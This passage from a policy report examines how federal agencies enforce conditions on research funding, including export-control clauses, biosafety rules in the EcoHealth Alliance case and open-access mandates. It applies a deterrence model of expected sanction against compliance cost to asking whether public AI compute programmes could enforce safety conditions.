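Universities object most to the loss of research and the exclusion of foreign students. The two surveys recorded 31 refusals at 20 universities over about a year in total, though several clauses could belong to the same award. In several cases in 2007, the university took the award but graduate students couldn't work on the project. These numbers are small for universities of this size, but they leave out projects that scientists never applied for because they expected a restriction, which nobody has counted.

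Delay affected many more projects. In the first survey, universities recorded how long they took to resolve 74 of the clauses, and 55 of those took more than a month. One university told its industrial partner from the start that it couldn't accept limits on publication or on participants' nationality. It then spent seven months negotiating the publication clause, after which the Defense Department insisted that no foreign nationals could take part. The university expected to turn down the subcontract, which was worth millions of dollars.

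Some of the caution comes from the universities themselves. According to Export Compliance Daily (2020), the Association of University Export Control Officers told the Defense Department that many members knew of cases in which a poor understanding of the rules had delayed or even prevented research. Universities in the 2007 survey also interpreted the same clause differently, so one would refuse an award on terms that another would accept. Compliance officers understandably err on the side of refusing, because wrongly allowing a project could expose the university to prosecution, while wrongly blocking one may annoy a professor.

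The security agencies argue that openness gives foreign governments an easy route to American technology. A Homeland Security official told Congress in 2019 that China, Iran and Russia were working to acquire controlled technologies illegally, including through universities. GAO's 2006 report *Export Controls* described the cost of such losses as "significant but unquantifiable". It also noted that government and industry officials were increasingly putting restrictive language into contracts for research that universities considered fundamental. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) that GAO had buried this finding and not pursued it.

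University officials generally don't deny the threat, but many find the agencies' warnings unhelpful. One association told GAO that in 2015 the FBI had asked universities to report researchers who published in international journals or attended international conferences, as most successful scientists do, and graduate students who worked in the laboratory late at night. The association also said that when universities asked for recent examples of foreign students stealing controlled technology, the FBI often cited cases more than ten years old. The FBI has since worked with a university-led group to produce unclassified material for academics.

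The lack of recent public cases makes the restrictions hard to judge, though it doesn't prove that theft is rare, since agencies may keep their best evidence classified. The agencies have also not always targeted their own efforts carefully. In 2022 GAO found that Homeland Security had ranked roughly 150 universities for outreach, and that both the department and the FBI had based their priorities on a single risk factor. Universities can count the awards they refused and the months they spent negotiating, but the agencies have published no comparable estimate of how much technology the clauses have kept from leaving the country. Without one, it is difficult to defend restricting research that anyone could otherwise read in a journal.

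## Safety conditions on pathogen research

Export controls apply no matter who pays for the research, but the main American safety rules for engineering viruses and bacteria apply mostly to institutions that take federal money. Of the seven cases, this one is closest in purpose to a safety condition on AI, because the rules are meant to prevent accidents that could hurt people far outside the laboratory. In the best-documented enforcement action, against the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, more than four years passed between a missing report and a suspension, and NIH caused a good part of that delay.

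### How biosafety came to depend on funding

In 1976 NIH issued guidelines for research with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. NIH made following them a condition of its awards, and they still apply to institutions that receive NIH support and do such research (NIH 2026). Each institution must register a local biosafety committee with NIH. The committee reviews experiments, but it needs NIH's approval to lower a project's containment level, which determines the physical precautions the laboratory must take. The levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

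Later policies covered narrower and more worrying kinds of research. A 2012 policy addressed "dual use research of concern", legitimate work that could be misused to cause serious harm, and a second policy gave institutions their own oversight duties (Federal Register, 2014). In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The pause covered work reasonably likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a framework under which NIH could send a risky project to the department for review before funding it.

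In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the two lines of oversight into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR, a universities' association, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments needing review. Universities had prepared for it anyway, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

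A company that takes no federal money has none of these duties. Separate regulations still control who may hold listed pathogens and toxins, and developing biological weapons is a crime. But such a company can engineer an unlisted microbe without a registered committee or a review of whether the experiment is worth the risk.

### What outsiders can learn about compliance

Institutions must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations of the recombinant DNA guidelines to NIH within 30 days, and the more serious exposures immediately. Anyone who wants to count these reports has to request them under the Freedom of Information Act. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because a university that files many reports may have dangerous laboratories or may just report its incidents more fully.

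NIH proposed in August 2026 to replace the guidelines with a broader biosafety policy. The current guidelines cover only engineered genetic material, so they don't cover work on a dangerous virus in its natural form. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the draft would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". NIH would have to approve each institution's written promise to comply every four years. Institutions would send NIH only the more serious incident reports, but they would have to post every report on a public website. Public posting would make compliance much easier to study, but it would also give laboratories a new reason not to report small accidents, so changes in the number of reports might show little about safety at first.

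Decisions about which projects need a higher review are also hard to judge from outside. The HHS Office of Inspector General described some of these decisions in detail in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit of three awards to EcoHealth worth about $8 million. NIH sent none of the three to the health department for review. NIAID, the NIH institute that funds research on infectious diseases, had told its staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to refer a project to its own internal committee. For one of the awards, staff noticed a possible concern on 30 April 2020, questioned EcoHealth, and concluded a week later, without referring the project to the committee, that it needed no further review.

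The auditors did not assess whether that decision was scientifically correct, but they recommended that NIH check whether staff were following the instruction. Whatever the merits of this project, the arrangement was weak because the institute that wanted to fund the research also decided whether anyone else should examine it.

### The growth limit in EcoHealth's grant

EcoHealth studies how diseases pass from animals to people. In May 2014 NIAID gave it a grant to study coronaviruses in bats, and EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), the decision that debarred EcoHealth, describes what followed.

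In May 2016 NIAID read EcoHealth's annual progress report and suspected that some of the work might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that its engineered viruses were very unlikely to be able to cause disease, and offered to stop and tell NIAID if any of them grew much better than expected. NIAID accepted this and wrote a limit into the award. If an engineered virus grew more than ten times (one "log") better than its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments with it and send NIAID the data.

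This safety condition was well designed. It set a numerical threshold for particular experiments, and the recipient had proposed much of it. But NIAID handled it carelessly. It left the term out of the 2017 award notice by mistake. When it restored the term in June 2018, it required EcoHealth to notify the agency "immediately" but no longer required it to stop work. The auditors found no evidence that NIH had clearly explained how, or how fast, EcoHealth should give this notice.

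### The missing report

The fifth year of the grant ended in May 2019, and EcoHealth's report on that year was due at the end of September. NIH could not enforce the deadline by holding back the next year's money, as it usually does, because it had already renewed the grant on 24 July. EcoHealth opened a draft of the report in NIH's online system on the day of the renewal but did not submit it.

NIH's manual required officials to follow up on a late report within 30 days. They first asked EcoHealth for its late report on 23 July 2021, almost 22 months after the deadline, and EcoHealth submitted it 11 days later.

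NIH had meanwhile tried to punish EcoHealth for reasons unrelated to the overdue report. In April 2020, while reviewing allegations that the Wuhan institute had released the virus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic, it told EcoHealth to stop paying the institute. Five days later it terminated the whole grant "for convenience". The auditors found that the rules then in force did not allow NIH to end the grant for that reason, and that NIH had not told EcoHealth it could appeal. EcoHealth appealed anyway, and in July NIH reinstated the grant but immediately suspended work under it. NIH also awarded EcoHealth two new grants that year, in June and September. Throughout this period, NIH did not notice that the report was overdue, which might have given it a sound reason to act.

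When the report finally came, NIH concluded that one of the Wuhan experiments had probably passed the tenfold limit. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe the experiment had any connection to the COVID-19 virus. EcoHealth answered that it had already described the experiment in its fourth-year report. To check, NIH asked in November 2021 for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth did not have copies and forwarded the request to the institute, but NIH never received the notebooks. Federal rules required EcoHealth's contract with the institute to guarantee access to the institute's records, but the contract had no such clause.

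The inspector general's audit, published in January 2023, found that NIH had missed chances to oversee the research, and that EcoHealth had reported late, failed to obtain the records and charged the government $89,171 in costs that the rules did not allow. EcoHealth repaid the money, though it disputed some of the costs.

### EcoHealth's defence

EcoHealth defended itself on four points, and some of its arguments were better than others.

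EcoHealth said that its staff had uploaded the late report in July 2019, that NIH's system then locked them out because the grant had been renewed, and that NIH had not returned its phone calls. But NIH's computer logs show someone from EcoHealth using the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. The only lock they record was on a password in July 2021, and it didn't prevent access. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, gave a different explanation in an October 2021 email. He wrote that because NIH had renewed the grant, "we assumed we didn't need to" file.

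EcoHealth's scientific defence was stronger. The experiment counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which come from dead virus as well as live. Virologists usually measure growth by counting infectious virus. EcoHealth also argued that the difference appeared early in the experiment and had gone by the end, and that the number of mice was small. The award term didn't specify how to measure growth, so whether the growth had exceeded the limit was open to dispute. Democratic staff on the House subcommittee investigating the pandemic, who were less hostile to EcoHealth than their Republican colleagues, still found that the growth "arguably" exceeded it.

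EcoHealth also claimed that it had reported the result in time, in April 2018, and that NIH raised no objection when they spoke that July. If so, NIH missed the result as well. The auditors agreed with NIH that a figure in an annual report does not count as immediate notification. If the experiment was from the fourth year, it took place under the 2017 award notice, from which NIAID had accidentally dropped the term. HHS treated the limit as continuous, and NIAID's 2016 letter had set it out, but the omission would have given EcoHealth's lawyers grounds to argue that the limit did not apply.

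EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had asked for the notebooks 18 months after ordering it to stop paying the Wuhan Institute of Virology, when relations between the US and Chinese governments were terrible. By then the institute had no American money to lose, so it is hard to see how EcoHealth could have got them. HHS replied that EcoHealth had merely forwarded NIH's letter and had made no reasonable effort to obtain them. EcoHealth's worse failure was to fund the institute years earlier without securing a right to see the records.

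### From breach to debarment

HHS suspended EcoHealth from new federal awards on 15 May 2024, two weeks after Daszak testified at a House hearing. In January 2025 EcoHealth dismissed him, offered to appoint an independent monitor and promised to give up work on engineered viruses. HHS decided that these changes "came too late" to be believable. On 17 January it debarred EcoHealth for five years, counted from the suspension, although debarment usually lasts no more than three years.

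The table gives the time to each sanction in completed months, counted both from the date the report was due, 30 September 2019, and from the date NIH received it, 3 August 2021.

| Sanction | Date | Time since the report was due | Time since NIH received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra conditions on two other EcoHealth grants | 6 January 2022 | 2 years 3 months | 5 months |
| End of the Wuhan institute's share of the grant | 19 August 2022 | 2 years 10 months | 1 year |
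| Suspension from new federal awards | 15 May 2024 | 4 years 7 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Debarment | 17 January 2025 | 5 years 3 months | 3 years 5 months |

The delay is longer if measured from the experiment itself. NIH says the experiment took place between June 2018 and May 2019, five to six years before the suspension, and EcoHealth says it took place even earlier.

HHS debarred EcoHealth for failing to report, failing to produce records and giving inaccurate explanations. It did not have to show that the research was the kind of gain-of-function work the government had stopped funding, and NIAID had twice decided that it wasn't. *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025), a press release from the Republican-led House Oversight Committee, went further than HHS and attributed the debarment to EcoHealth "facilitating" such research.

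HHS had already debarred the Wuhan institute in September 2023, for ten years. The process took only two months because the institute never responded. The debarment probably cost the institute little money, since NIH had cut off its funding in 2020.

An ordinary recipient with the same late report probably would not have faced any of this. NIH began looking closely at EcoHealth because of the pandemic, and Congress kept up the pressure for years. The case shows that the government can impose a heavy sanction for breaking a safety condition. It provides very little evidence of how often breaches go unnoticed, though this one went unnoticed for almost two years at an agency that already had concerns about the work.

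### The executive order of May 2025

*Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House order that overtook the 2024 policy, relied on funding bans. It required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. They also had to stop funding other life-science research there that could threaten public health or security. Within the United States, agencies had to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until a new policy was ready.

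The order also changed the terms of ordinary grants. Health and other agencies must put the following into every life-science award:

- The recipient agrees that complying with the order is material to the government's decision to pay, in the sense used by the False Claims Act.
- The recipient certifies that it doesn't take part in or fund dangerous research abroad that breaks the order.
- The government may treat a researcher's violation as the institution's own.
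- A violator may lose its current federal funding at once, and may be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

The first term tries to settle in advance whether a requirement is material, a point on which False Claims Act cases often fail. It would help prosecutors but wouldn't guarantee a win, because the Supreme Court held in *Escobar* that the government can't make a requirement material just by labelling it so. Continuing to pay after learning of a breach would also still count against the government. EcoHealth had three active NIH grants in May 2024, nearly three years after NIH received the late report. A defendant with that history could argue that the breach hadn't mattered much to NIH, even if the contract called the requirement material.

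The last two terms make the institution responsible for each of its laboratories. A large university could in theory lose all its federal life-science money because of one researcher. That gives administrators a strong reason to supervise risky work, though agencies might hesitate to impose the full penalty.

NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed some of the order's safeguards in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, but warned that the order also threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American debate, the suspension paused 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so critics doubted that it belonged in the same category as a potential pandemic virus.

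### The policy that replaced the old rules

The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to write the new policy. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that month that the deadline had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virus research. The policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven broad ways and could seriously harm society. Research that only might do so can still get funding after the following steps.

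1. Before applying, the lead scientist decides whether the project could fall under the definition and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application.
2. If the answer is yes, the scientist and a review committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the project, they also write a plan for keeping the work out of the banned category.
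3. A single national review body, separate from the funding agency, examines the plan and makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days.
4. If the agency funds the project, the plan becomes part of the award, and the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following it.
5. If the research later seems to fall into the banned category, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

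Several of these steps would have helped in the EcoHealth case. The 24-hour deadline replaces an undefined "immediately", and an outside body makes the recommendation that NIAID's staff used to make among themselves. The review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of the attestations in which scientists answered no, a kind of check missing from NIH's oversight of genomic data users. But the words "may" and "up to" allow the review body to audit none.

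The policy's effect depends heavily on how scientists read its definition. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told Huxiu's source that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology also objected that the broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Because scientists can lose five years of funding for misreading the definition, its vagueness will lead cautious ones to avoid harmless projects. It also lets scientists who take more risks plausibly say they misunderstood.

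The policy mostly exempts purely computational work, including using models to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

The new system was barely running by early December 2026, with no public sign of its review body or its guidance. Agencies should have set up the body by 18 October and issued the guidance by 17 November, though another passage in the policy gives them until January for the guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the paused projects stay paused until both exist. Their scientists have therefore had no funding for that work since 2025, although nobody has accused them of breaking a rule.

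Agencies are unlikely to have sanctioned anyone under the new policy yet, because they have until mid-January 2027 to write its penalties into their awards. The 2024 policy has no useful record either, because the order superseded it the day before it was due to start.

### Research without federal money

The new policy covers some privately funded work. An institution that takes federal life-science money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research in all its laboratories, whoever funds the work, and report it each year to its main federal funder.

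A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. If it doesn't, it may find it harder to get federal money later, but that is no deterrent to a company that never planned to apply. (An AI developer that trains on its own chips would be in much the same position.) According to a footnote in the policy, stopping such research everywhere in the country would take a new statute.

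The 2025 order asked for a strategy on privately funded research by the start of November 2025, and a proposal for any legislation it needed. In July 2026 the policy still described this as something a working group would explore. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a Senate bill sponsored by Rand Paul, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by law. A future president could not abolish that board by issuing another policy, but the bill is aimed at government-funded research, so it would leave most privately funded research uncovered.

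## Why some conditions held and others did not

Recipients of federal money can lose something by breaking a condition, but the size and likelihood of the loss varied greatly across the seven cases. Two cases appear twice in the table because each involved separate conditions with different records.

| Condition | Cost to the recipient | How a breach comes to light | Who must act | Size of the sanction | Timing | Result |
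|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March-in: license an invention if the public's needs go unmet | High: loss of exclusivity | Petition, then formal fact-finding | Head of the agency or a delegate | A forced licence | Usually after a product is on sale; an appeal can suspend it | Never used; a few concessions, cause uncertain |
| Report inventions and elect title | Low per report, but it recurs for years | Mostly the owner's own reports | Funding agency | Loss of the patent | Often years later | Many late or missing reports; at least one patent taken |
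| Justify a drug's price (1989–95) | Uncertain, possibly high | NIH asks for company documents | NIH | None in the model clause | After the drug is on sale | Some companies refused to sign; NIH dropped it |
| Make papers free to read | About ten minutes | Software checks a list | Nobody, unless the scientist offers an excuse | Delay to next year's money | Before the next payment | 75% before the hold, 82% after |
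| Deposit genomic data | Substantial work, and rivals gain access | An official compares the plan with the project | NIH grant staff | Money withheld | During the grant | Partial sharing; no listed sanctions up to 2018 |
| Use genomic data only as approved | Low for most users | Self-reports, renewals, publications | NIH | Usually one to six months without access | Usually after the misuse | 78 known violations; the true number is unknown |
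| Restrict publication or foreign staff | High: lost openness and students | Export investigations, warnings from colleagues | Prosecutors or export agencies | From no fine to prison | Often years later | Universities got most clauses reworded |
| Secure defence information | High | Self-scoring and insiders | Justice Department or a whistleblower | About $1 million in two settlements | Years later | Wider compliance unknown |
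| Report dangerous pathogen results | A paused experiment | The recipient's own report | NIH, then the health department | Five-year debarment | Over four years after the missed report | Heavy sanction, very late |

Only the condition on papers has compliance rates from before and after a change in enforcement. The other results are counts of sanctions, partial samples or single disputes, so the table is more useful for ruling out explanations than for proving one.

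### When a threat outweighs the cost

A recipient has a material reason to comply when p × L > C, where p is the chance that a breach leads to a sanction, L is the loss from that sanction, and C is the cost of complying. The chance p is the probability that the agency notices a breach multiplied by the probability that it then imposes a sanction. If an agency notices half of all breaches and sanctions a tenth of those, p is 5 percent.

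The numbers in the next two examples are illustrative. Suppose it costs a scientist $100 in time to deposit a paper. If NIH finds that the paper is missing, it holds the next year's money, and covering salaries during the delay costs the laboratory $5,000. Software catches nine in ten missing papers, so the expected loss from not depositing is 0.9 × $5,000 = $4,500, or 45 times the cost of complying. Even if NIH caught only one missing paper in 30, the expected loss would be about $167, still more than the cost of complying.

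Suppose a drug company could satisfy a march-in petition by licensing a competitor, which would cost it $200 million in profit. If it refuses and the agency marches in, it loses the same $200 million plus $10 million in legal fees. No agency has granted any of about a dozen requests, but twelve refusals in a row would happen more than half the time even if each request had a 5 percent chance of success. At 5 percent, the expected loss from refusing is $10.5 million, about a twentieth of the cost of complying.

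A higher p would hardly help. The agency would have to march in more than 95 percent of the time before the company preferred to license voluntarily, because the order costs it little more than compliance would have. If the company kept its monopoly during a long appeal, L could fall below C, and then even certain enforcement would not persuade it to comply. Like a march-in order, NIH's hold only makes people do late what they should have done earlier, but it works because the delay hurts the scientist, while a patent owner profits from it.

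On the same figures, a company can still gain from a small concession. A $5 million discount is worth offering if it cuts the chance of an order from 5 percent to 1 percent, because that reduces the expected loss by $8.4 million. Abbott's partial price cut on Norvir would fit this pattern, if the petition caused it at all.

The size of the loss also depends on how much the recipient values what is taken. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026) found that recipients declined to keep title to 21 percent of the inventions they disclosed in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, usually because they saw little commercial potential. The threat of losing title to such inventions would not deter them. Small companies declined title to only 8 percent of their inventions, compared with 28 percent for large companies, so small companies probably worry more about losing title by missing a deadline.

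This assumes that a recipient who complies will keep the award. If the agency might cancel it anyway, with probability q, the test becomes (p − q) × L > C. With p at 30 percent and q at 25 percent, complying lowers the risk by only five percentage points. *Appropriations Presidentialism* (Lawrence, Pasachoff and Price 2025) argues that the second Trump administration has claimed power to condition, delay and cancel federal spending on an unprecedented scale, which would raise q.

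### Five explanations

An agency is more likely to notice a breach when compliance is easy to check. *Neither carrots nor sticks?* (Anger, Wendelborn and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with open-science staff at 16 funding agencies in Europe and North America. One interviewee thought that about 70 percent of the papers their agency funded were free to read, but had "no idea" whether scientists were sharing their data. Others said that papers were simpler to police because the rules were more "black and white". The pathogen case fits this explanation worst. An overdue annual report is about the easiest breach to spot, yet NIH took almost 22 months to ask EcoHealth for its report.

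An automatic sanction would have removed the need for someone at NIH to act. *Public Funding and Open Access to Research* reports that average monthly manuscript submissions rose from 5,158 in 2012 to 7,931 in 2013, after NIH announced its hold on grant money. The average was still 7,057 in 2014, so the rise was probably not just researchers quickly submitting a backlog of old papers. But most of the rise in compliance came before NIH held back any money, which is the strongest evidence against the automatic sanction as the explanation.

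Recipients who need further awards have something to lose even after the current work ends. One funder told Anger and colleagues that once an award had ended, all it could do was withhold a future grant until the scientist published the previous trial. The National Science Foundation, unlike NIH, doesn't release its money year by year, according to NC State University, so it would have less to hold back. Needing more money gives recipients a reason to comply only if the agency checks their record before making another award. NIH gave EcoHealth two new grants while its report was overdue.

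Paying insiders to report helps where outsiders can't see the breach, as with a university's computer security. The two settlements show that insiders can get a university penalized, but not that fear of insiders made universities secure their computers. The government alleged that Penn State's failures went on for five years. Paying insiders explains the papers case least well, because compliance there was the highest measured in the table and nobody was paid to inform.

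Officials are also more willing to use mild sanctions than harsh ones. NIH, for example, has briefly suspended genomic data users. Many funders won't impose even mild sanctions, and almost everyone Anger and colleagues interviewed preferred incentives to sanctions. One interviewee argued that cutting off funding wouldn't get the data shared.

Invention reporting fits this last explanation badly in two ways. The Army took Campbell Plastics' patent, a severe penalty, without having to show any harm. The usual response, however, is so mild that it may not deter anyone. Foley & Lardner (2026), a law firm, advises owners who have missed reports that a good-faith effort to fill the gaps will very likely satisfy the agency. Owners can even elect title in the reporting system long after the deadline. To deter, even a mild sanction has to leave an owner worse off than complying would have, after allowing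 for the chance of escaping it.

None of the five explanations fits every case. The most promising combination is easy checking and a sanction that takes effect without an official's decision, because together they raise both parts of p. But only the papers case had both, and only for part of its history.

### Certainty and severity

Research on crime offers some independent support for treating certainty of punishment as the most important factor. A review of deterrence by NSI (2024), a research firm, concludes that the likelihood of punishment affects behaviour most, then its speed, then its severity. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, reports that scientists have found no evidence that a harsher experience of prison makes people less likely to reoffend.

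Under the p × L test, likelihood and severity are interchangeable, since doubling either doubles the expected loss. People seem to give likelihood more weight. One possible reason is that getting caught is embarrassing whatever the formal penalty, and a scientist whose mistake holds up the university's grant would feel that embarrassment too. But much of the research on this concerns individuals who commit crimes, and a drug company with a legal department may act more in line with the expected loss.

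The severity of a sanction can also make agencies less likely to impose it. Pasachoff (2014), in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, describes federal agencies' long reluctance to cut off funds to state and local governments. A common argument for this reluctance is that a cut-off hurts the people the programme is meant to help. Pasachoff thinks agencies should threaten cut-offs more often. Relying on heavy penalties risks lowering the expected loss from a breach. If, hypothetically, an agency replaced a $5,000 penalty that it imposed for 90 percent of breaches with a $1 million penalty that it imposed for one in a thousand, the expected loss would fall from $4,500 to $1,000.

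### Was it enforcement at all?

The conditions that held may simply have taken little money or effort to meet. This is the most serious rival explanation, because no case in the table combines a demanding condition with high measured compliance. The record therefore can't show that an automatic hold would make people meet a demanding condition.

Ease of compliance was not enough by itself, though. Depositing a paper took ten minutes during the voluntary period too, and most scientists didn't do it. *Open access*, a commercial publisher's account of that period, cites a survey in which 85 percent of NIH-funded authors had heard of the policy but only 18 percent knew much about it. A fifth of authors said they had meant to submit a paper but had not got around to it. For authors like these, the hold may have worked mainly as a reminder. The p × L test doesn't account for this because it assumes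 that recipients know the rule and weigh up whether to follow it.

Another possibility is that scientists share because their colleagues expect it. *Funders' open access mandates* (Céspedes, Hare and colleagues, 2026) compared about 5 million papers from 36 funders with papers from other funders and papers that reported no funding. Free access increased in all three groups after 2020, including among authors with no funder to punish them. Comparing a single funder's papers before and after its policy can therefore overstate the policy's effect. But papers from the 36 funders were more likely to be free to read in every broad field except the arts and humanities, so the funders may have added to the general trend.

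The evidence on data sharing favours norms more strongly. *How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2026) scored 6.9 million biomedical papers from 0 to 10 on how they made their data available. Structural biology averaged 5.6 and genomics 5.2, compared with 3.9 for clinical research and 3.5 for public health. Genomics researchers have been expected to share data rapidly since the 1990s. Privacy also explains some of the gap, because clinical researchers often can't publish their patients' records.

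Samuel and Mietchen found no clear improvement after any major funder introduced or tightened a data-sharing policy. The average score for NIH-funded papers fell by about a quarter of a point after NIH's 2023 policy. But scores were falling across the whole literature, and many of the later papers must have come from grants awarded before 2023, which weakens the drop as evidence against the policy. NIH-funded papers also scored near the top in almost every discipline that NIH funds. This could be because of NIH's rules or because the laboratories it funds are better equipped.

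Norms can't easily explain why NIH and Canada's health research agency, which fund the same kind of work, got such different results. A legal duty doesn't reliably produce compliance either. *Monitoring compliance with governmental and institutional open access policies across Spanish universities* (2018) found lower compliance than expected, even where a university's own policy reinforced a national law, and found no clear reason for it. That makes it less likely that the 2007 law caused the jump in NIH's figures without help from the journals.

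The seven cases were chosen for their interesting records, so they can't isolate a cause. Comparing more funders helps, but few enforce their rules. *Funders' Expectations for Open Science in Cardiovascular Research* looked at eight funders that require or recommend data sharing and found that only two described how they monitor it. Céspedes and colleagues did not compare the details of funders' policies, so their figures can't separate the effect of a penalty from that of a good archive. A funder could learn much more by introducing a hold for a random half of its grants and comparing the two halves a year later.

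### Obeying a condition without serving its purpose

Recipients can also obey a condition without achieving its purpose. The share of biomedical papers with a statement about data availability rose from about 2 percent in 2011 to 68 percent in 2025, according to Samuel and Mietchen. Over the same period, the share offering data only on request rose from almost nothing to more than 19 percent. They cite two studies that tested such offers by emailing authors, who honoured fewer than two in five requests in one study and fewer than one in five in the other. An author can satisfy a rule that asks for a statement without sharing the data.

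At the end of 2018 a standards group recommended a specific machine-readable label for these statements. The following year 40 percent of papers with a statement carried the correct label, up from almost none. Yet those papers scored slightly lower on data sharing than papers that had only a plain heading. Because publishers choose the label while authors decide what to share, a high rate of correct labelling was not evidence that more data was shared.

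The government is supposed to learn from invention reports which inventions it may use for free. GAO's *Technology Transfer*, a review of more than 2,000 patents issued in 1997, found that the records of these rights were inaccurate, incomplete and inconsistent, and that the government didn't always know which inventions it could use. The government can also have the information without the proper report, as when Campbell Plastics gave the Army the technical details of an invention but didn't list it on the form.

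With papers, complying with the condition comes closer to achieving its purpose, because the public can read a deposited paper. It is harder to measure whether more people do. *Examining the Impact of the National Institutes of Health Public Access Policy* found that NIH-funded papers from 2009 in the archive had averaged about 29 citations after five years, compared with 24 for those outside it. Archived papers were also cited more than others in the same journal. But as with GAO's similar finding, researchers may have been more likely to deposit their better work. Citations also reflect use only by other researchers, not by the patients and doctors the policy was also meant to serve.

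## What the record predicts for compute

American public compute programmes require users to apply, report on their work and keep their accounts secure. Their published terms deal much less with the safety of the AI models that users build. A government that wanted safety conditions would therefore add them to rules written for scientists, though some of those rules carry penalties similar to NIH's withholding of grant money.

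### What programmes ask of users now

NAIRR, the US national AI research resource, began as a pilot in 2024 and has supported more than 800 research projects, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF is now turning it into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) reports winning a $35 million award to run NAIRR's operations centre for five years.

In a 2024 call for proposals, the NAIRR Pilot asked project leaders for two-paragraph updates after one month and three months, then a three-page final report. It also expected them to publish their results. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page describes twelve-month awards, which start-ups and small businesses can apply for if they have a federal grant. The page lists AI safety as a subject applicants can study, but that doesn't require them to build safe models.

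The Energy Department's supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories have stricter reporting rules. INCITE, a programme open to companies and foreign researchers, allocates up to 60 percent of the time on them. Under its published policies, it bases awards on scientific merit and technical readiness, and requires quarterly reports (INCITE, 2024). The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Quarterly and Year-End Reporting* rules bar everyone on a project from submitting computing jobs if a report is more than 30 days late. After 90 days, they lose their accounts. Argonne lifts the penalty within three business days of receiving the report.

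ACCESS, a network of research computers that NSF supports, puts more limits on use. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) reserves allocations for education and for open research that scientists intend to publish, and forbids using them for financial gain. Every user accepts the policy personally and does so again every 12 months.

The Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, involves more companies. The White House's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the Energy Department to build a platform for training scientific models on federal supercomputers and data. The department must vet users, set cybersecurity standards for outside collaborators and write standard agreements, including CRADAs. The order doesn't require anyone to test a model before release or report incidents afterwards, though individual agreements could. The programme produced 297 projects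 in its first year, according to the Energy Department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

The UK's AI Research Resource and EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing programme, also give users direct access to publicly funded machines, as Davies and Vipra describe. Both programmes could apply lessons from the American cases about timing and checking, but they would need their own sanctions, because the False Claims Act and federal debarment exist only in American law.

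Argonne's rules allow it to block projects as a penalty, but they don't show how often it has done so. INCITE comes closer to disclosing a sanction, since it has declined some requests to renew multi-year allocations. It often did so because the project had changed its scope or made too little progress.

### How compute differs from the earlier cases

A compute allocation works much like access to NIH's genomic data. In both cases, the user applies, signs an agreement and receives a benefit that the provider can withdraw. Several features of compute make conditions easier to enforce than they were at NIH, and others make them harder.

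The provider meters every job, so it can log who used which chips and for how long. It could therefore calculate what share of large training runs users had registered, a figure that agencies lack for inventions and genomic data. But the log doesn't show what a model is for, and users can give misleading descriptions, as NIH has found with data requests.

The provider can also stop access at once. Empire AI, a computing consortium in New York State, reserves the right to suspend or end a user's access at any time without notice.

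But the threat to stop access weakens as the user draws down the allocation. A patent can be valuable for many years, while a developer that has used 90 percent of its compute has little left to lose. Computing centres encourage early use because idle chips are wasteful. Under the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Pullback Policy*, projects in ALCC, another Energy Department programme, must use half their allocation within seven months or lose the shortfall. An INCITE project that has used less than half by 1 September can lose up to a third of what remains, and more if it has used less than a third. These rules make sense for scientific computing, but they would make it harder for a provider to enforce a duty that came due late in the year.

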